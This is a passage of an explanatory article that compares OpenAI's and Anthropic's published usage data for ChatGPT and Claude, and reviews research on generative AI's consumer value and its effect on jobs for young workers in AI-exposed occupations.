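Users differ greatly in how much they value the tools. In a presentation of the results, Collis reported figures showing that 44% of users would give them up for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse even $400. Those 12% contribute at least $49 to the $98 average (0.122 × $400), so about one user in eight accounts for about half of it.

Later surveys found higher values. *What is Generative AI Worth?* gives estimates from July 2025 and March 2026:

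| United States | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Average value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Total surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The median value users place on a month of access more than tripled, so the increase wasn't confined to a few enthusiasts. But the median is still less than a tenth of the mean.

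These estimates are good evidence that generative AI is worth far more to people than they pay for it. They are weaker evidence for the claim about non-work use, because the surveys covered all uses of all such tools, including work uses such as finishing reports early with ChatGPT. Splitting the surplus by the shares of work and personal messages would assume that both kinds are worth the same on average, which the surveys didn't test.

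Internet browsing records give more direct evidence on life outside work. In a study described in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Michael Blank, Miao Ben Zhang and a co-author found that adopting ChatGPT caused people to spend more time on leisure browsing. This may be because they finish online chores faster and have more free time. If so, the gain is real but not counted in GDP, and its value depends on how much people enjoy the extra browsing.

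## Why the results differ, and the dispute over automation and jobs

The September 2025 Index report and the ChatGPT paper came out on the same day, and journalists immediately compared them. *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic's Claude has the edge* (Nolan, 2025) described ChatGPT as a personal or exploratory tool and Claude as a productivity tool for coding and business automation. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) likened ChatGPT to a search engine and noted that much of Claude's use was coding. People do use the two products differently, but the companies' categories make the difference look larger than it is.

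### How personal is each product?

OpenAI's classifier looks for signs of paid employment, so a student's essay should count as non-work. Anthropic puts coursework in a category of its own. To compare the two, coursework has to join personal use:

| | Claude.ai, November 2025 | ChatGPT, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 27% |
| Coursework | 19% | no separate figure |
| Personal | 35% | no separate figure |
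| All non-work | 54% | 73% |

The gap between Claude's 35% and ChatGPT's 73% appears to be 38 percentage points, but it is 19 points with coursework included. Anthropic writes that people mostly use Claude for work, but that is true only in the sense that work is the largest of its three categories.

The samples are also five months apart. ChatGPT's work share was still falling in late 2025, so a November sample of ChatGPT messages would probably have shown a somewhat wider gap. The ChatGPT paper's sampling gave long conversations no extra weight, which reduces the effect of comparing messages with conversations.

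The wording of the classifiers may matter more. OpenAI's labels a message as non-work unless it seems likely to be about employment, while Anthropic's chooses among three purposes. A bare request to shorten a paragraph gives no clue to its purpose, so the two classifiers may well treat it differently. Some homework may also be counted as employment in OpenAI's data, since an essay and an office report can look alike. These problems probably do not account for all 19 points, but nobody has run both classifiers on the same conversations to find out.

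### How much more coding is there on Claude?

Nolan contrasts 36% of Claude use with 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but the 36% covers every conversation that Anthropic matched to a task from a "computer and mathematical" occupation, while the 4.2% covers only messages about computer programming. A question about a statistical method or an office network could easily count towards Claude's figure but not ChatGPT's. Semafor put ChatGPT's share at just under 8%, evidently using a broader category.

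Using a narrower measure for Claude also reduces the gap. When Anthropic classified what conversations produced in 2026, code and other technical work made up about a sixth. OpenAI's figure for coding help that September was 4.6%. On these numbers, coding is three to four times as common on Claude, rather than almost nine times as in Nolan's comparison. These categories don't match exactly either, because OpenAI's includes explanations of programming concepts and Anthropic's category of code doesn't. But that difference should make Claude's lead look smaller than it is, so the lead is probably real.

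Shares also don't show volume. In June 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, of which 4.2%, or about 109 million, were about programming. Claude.ai would have needed about 300 million messages a day, more than a tenth of ChatGPT's traffic, for 36% of them to equal that number. The Index gives shares of samples without Claude's total traffic, so it can't show which chatbot people used more for coding, or that programmers had little use for ChatGPT.

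### Different users or different coverage?

Anthropic left Team and Enterprise accounts out of its September chat sample, and OpenAI also excluded business accounts, so coverage can't explain the difference between Claude.ai and consumer ChatGPT. It does explain why only Anthropic had figures for business software, since OpenAI didn't include API data. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* attributes the gap to coverage, but it incorrectly says that Anthropic included business accounts.

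Much of that difference probably comes from who uses each product. ChatGPT had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, and most of them don't write software. About 30% of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's 2026 survey had computer or mathematical jobs, although the survey left out infrequent users. Some people presumably use both products, perhaps Claude for code and ChatGPT for recipes. That would produce the same contrast even if both products had the same users. Neither dataset tracks people across both products, so neither can show how often this happens.

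Claude's user base is also becoming less specialised. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and finds that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid occupations and use Claude for personal matters more often than longer-standing users do. The 2025 contrast may therefore be partly due to the stage each product had reached.

### Why Asking and delegation both seemed to grow

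The two studies also seemed to disagree about where use was heading. On ChatGPT, Asking had grown to 52% of messages by July 2025 while Doing declined. On Claude.ai, directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. David Deming of Harvard, who co-wrote the ChatGPT paper, offered two reasons for the difference. The companies gave their classifiers different instructions and, more importantly in his view, Anthropic classified only messages that it could match to job tasks, whereas the ChatGPT paper covered all kinds of messages.

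The difference in instructions is a good explanation for the differing results. OpenAI's categories describe what the user wants, while Anthropic's describe how much the user takes part. If someone asks for five books about the Roman army and ends the conversation after getting the list, OpenAI would probably label the message Asking, and Anthropic might label the conversation directive because there was almost no back-and-forth. The same requests could therefore raise both the Asking share and the directive share.

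Deming's point about job tasks holds for ChatGPT. Since Doing is more common at work, its overall share falls when personal use grows faster, even if nobody changes how they use ChatGPT at work. Doing made up 56% of work messages and 40% of all messages, which implies that it made up about a third of non-work messages. At those rates, the fall in work messages from 47% to 27% of the total would by itself have lowered Doing's overall share by four or five percentage points.

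But Deming's description of Anthropic's method fits the first Index report better than the one he was discussing. The first report excluded conversations unrelated to job tasks, but Appel and colleagues list no such exclusion for August 2025. In November, 35% of Claude.ai conversations were personal, yet Anthropic classified 97% of all conversations as either automation or augmentation, so the count clearly included personal requests. If Anthropic removed the job-task filter between the first sample and August, Deming's reasoning implies that directive use should have fallen, but it rose by 12 points.

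By November 2025 directive use was back down to 32%, so there was much less of a disagreement left to explain.

### From a delegated task to a lost job

Nolan also reports that 77% of API use was automation. The ChatGPT paper has no comparable figure because it excludes OpenAI's API. Each of Anthropic's API records covers only one exchange, which hides any back-and-forth. The nearest match for consumer ChatGPT is Claude.ai, where automation was 49% at the time, but automation is a different measure from Doing.

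Users can automate a task, in Anthropic's sense, without handing over much judgement. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In November 2025, API users delegated far more often than chat users did, but gave Claude less autonomy on average.

Whether delegation eliminates jobs depends on information that isn't in the conversations, such as how much work clients order. Suppose ten translators spend half their time on first drafts, and their agency hands the drafts to Claude. Each document now takes half as much human work. If clients order as many documents as before, the agency needs five translators. If it cuts its prices and orders double, it still needs ten. The same is true of augmentation. If each translator works through every document with Claude and finishes in half the time, five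 could do the work of ten, even though every conversation looks collaborative.

The data would also be slow to reveal new occupations, because both companies sort work by existing O*NET activities. The economist Michael Strain was surprised that so much ChatGPT use was personal, but he still expects AI to have a large effect on the labour market. Writing in National Review, he argues that part of this effect will come through new occupations, since about 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 had not existed in 1940. (He discloses that he is doing some work with OpenAI.)

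Anthropic's workforce shows how delegation can change hiring without mass redundancies. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person rose, and human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior positions also became a smaller share of technical hiring. Few employers are likely to resemble Anthropic yet, because it sells the technology and builds its work around it, but researchers have found the same effect on junior staff in payroll data.

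### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study to link the Index to employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025. In the latest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using an earlier study's ratings of which tasks language models could speed up.

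They find no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, since separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Trends in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, differ little by age or exposure.

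On the current measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

The economists use the Index to ask whether the type of AI use matters. For each occupation, they measure how much of the related Claude use was automation and how much was augmentation. They then estimate how employment growth varied with each measure, holding the other and overall Claude use constant. The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure:

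| Age | Automation, March 2025 data | Automation, later data | Augmentation, March 2025 data | Augmentation, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

Both sets of data show a strong link between automation and weak employment among the youngest workers. The estimated links between augmentation and employment growth are small, and for workers under 41 they are indistinguishable from zero.

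The result depends on Claude conversations being a good guide to how employers use AI, which is doubtful. The Index assigns a conversation to an occupation whether or not the user works in it. The employment changes also start in late 2022, more than two years before the first Index report, so the analysis assumes that Claude use in 2025 resembles employers' earlier use of AI. If these problems only added random error, they would normally weaken the relationship rather than create it. But occupations with a lot of delegation may also differ in other ways that affected young workers.

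Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use the Index's figures for American states. They find that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But they call all their findings descriptive rather than causal.

### What else could explain the gap

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have suggested the rise as an alternative explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In the August version, adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changes the estimate for the youngest workers only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. The sensitivity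 measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

Remote work is another possible explanation. Using data from online profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the ADP data, accounting for it shrinks the gap only to 15.2 points.

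Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, halving the gap to about 9 points, with a wide margin of error. This is hard to interpret. Education could reflect a separate cause, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or it could be part of how AI has its effect, if language models are best at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the relative position of these occupations has fallen by 30 points since mid-2020, of which 13 reversed the boom. A return to normal wouldn't explain the other 17, which took the occupations below their pre-pandemic position.

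The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points more slowly in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points and was not statistically significant. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. The finding is therefore much more convincing for white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

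### The Yale Budget Lab's contrary reading

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee reached a more reassuring conclusion in an October 2025 study for the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. They examined how the mix of occupations across the whole labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. The occupational mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had started before AI was widely used. The study also found no clear relationship between employment and measures of exposure, automation or augmentation, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The Budget Lab still found no clear link in an analysis of 14 October 2026, according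 to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This conflicts less with the Stanford findings than headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among young workers in those groups is therefore at most about 0.6% of all employment in the sample, which an analysis of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Stanford economists agree that there is no economy-wide displacement. The remaining dispute is about how far the problem for young workers extends beyond ADP's clients, and how much of it AI caused.

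### Anthropic's "observed exposure"

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic uses the Index to build a measure of which jobs are at risk. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude enough for it at work. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. Anthropic then averages the task scores in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

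By this measure, actual use is well behind what is possible. Language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none.

Anthropic uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest coverage and among those with none. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would show a white-collar recession but could miss a smaller effect.

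Workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. Older workers had no such fall. This is similar to the Stanford result and comes from a different dataset, but it is only just statistically significant. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education. The study also gives augmentation half weight, which assumes that automation is the greater threat to jobs, so unlike the Stanford regressions, it can't be used to test that idea.

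A later study by Fairlie and Wu (2026), *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, adds to the uncertainty. They use the household survey to look at the summer of 2026, when they thought an effect might first become visible. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, even when they counted as unemployed those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.
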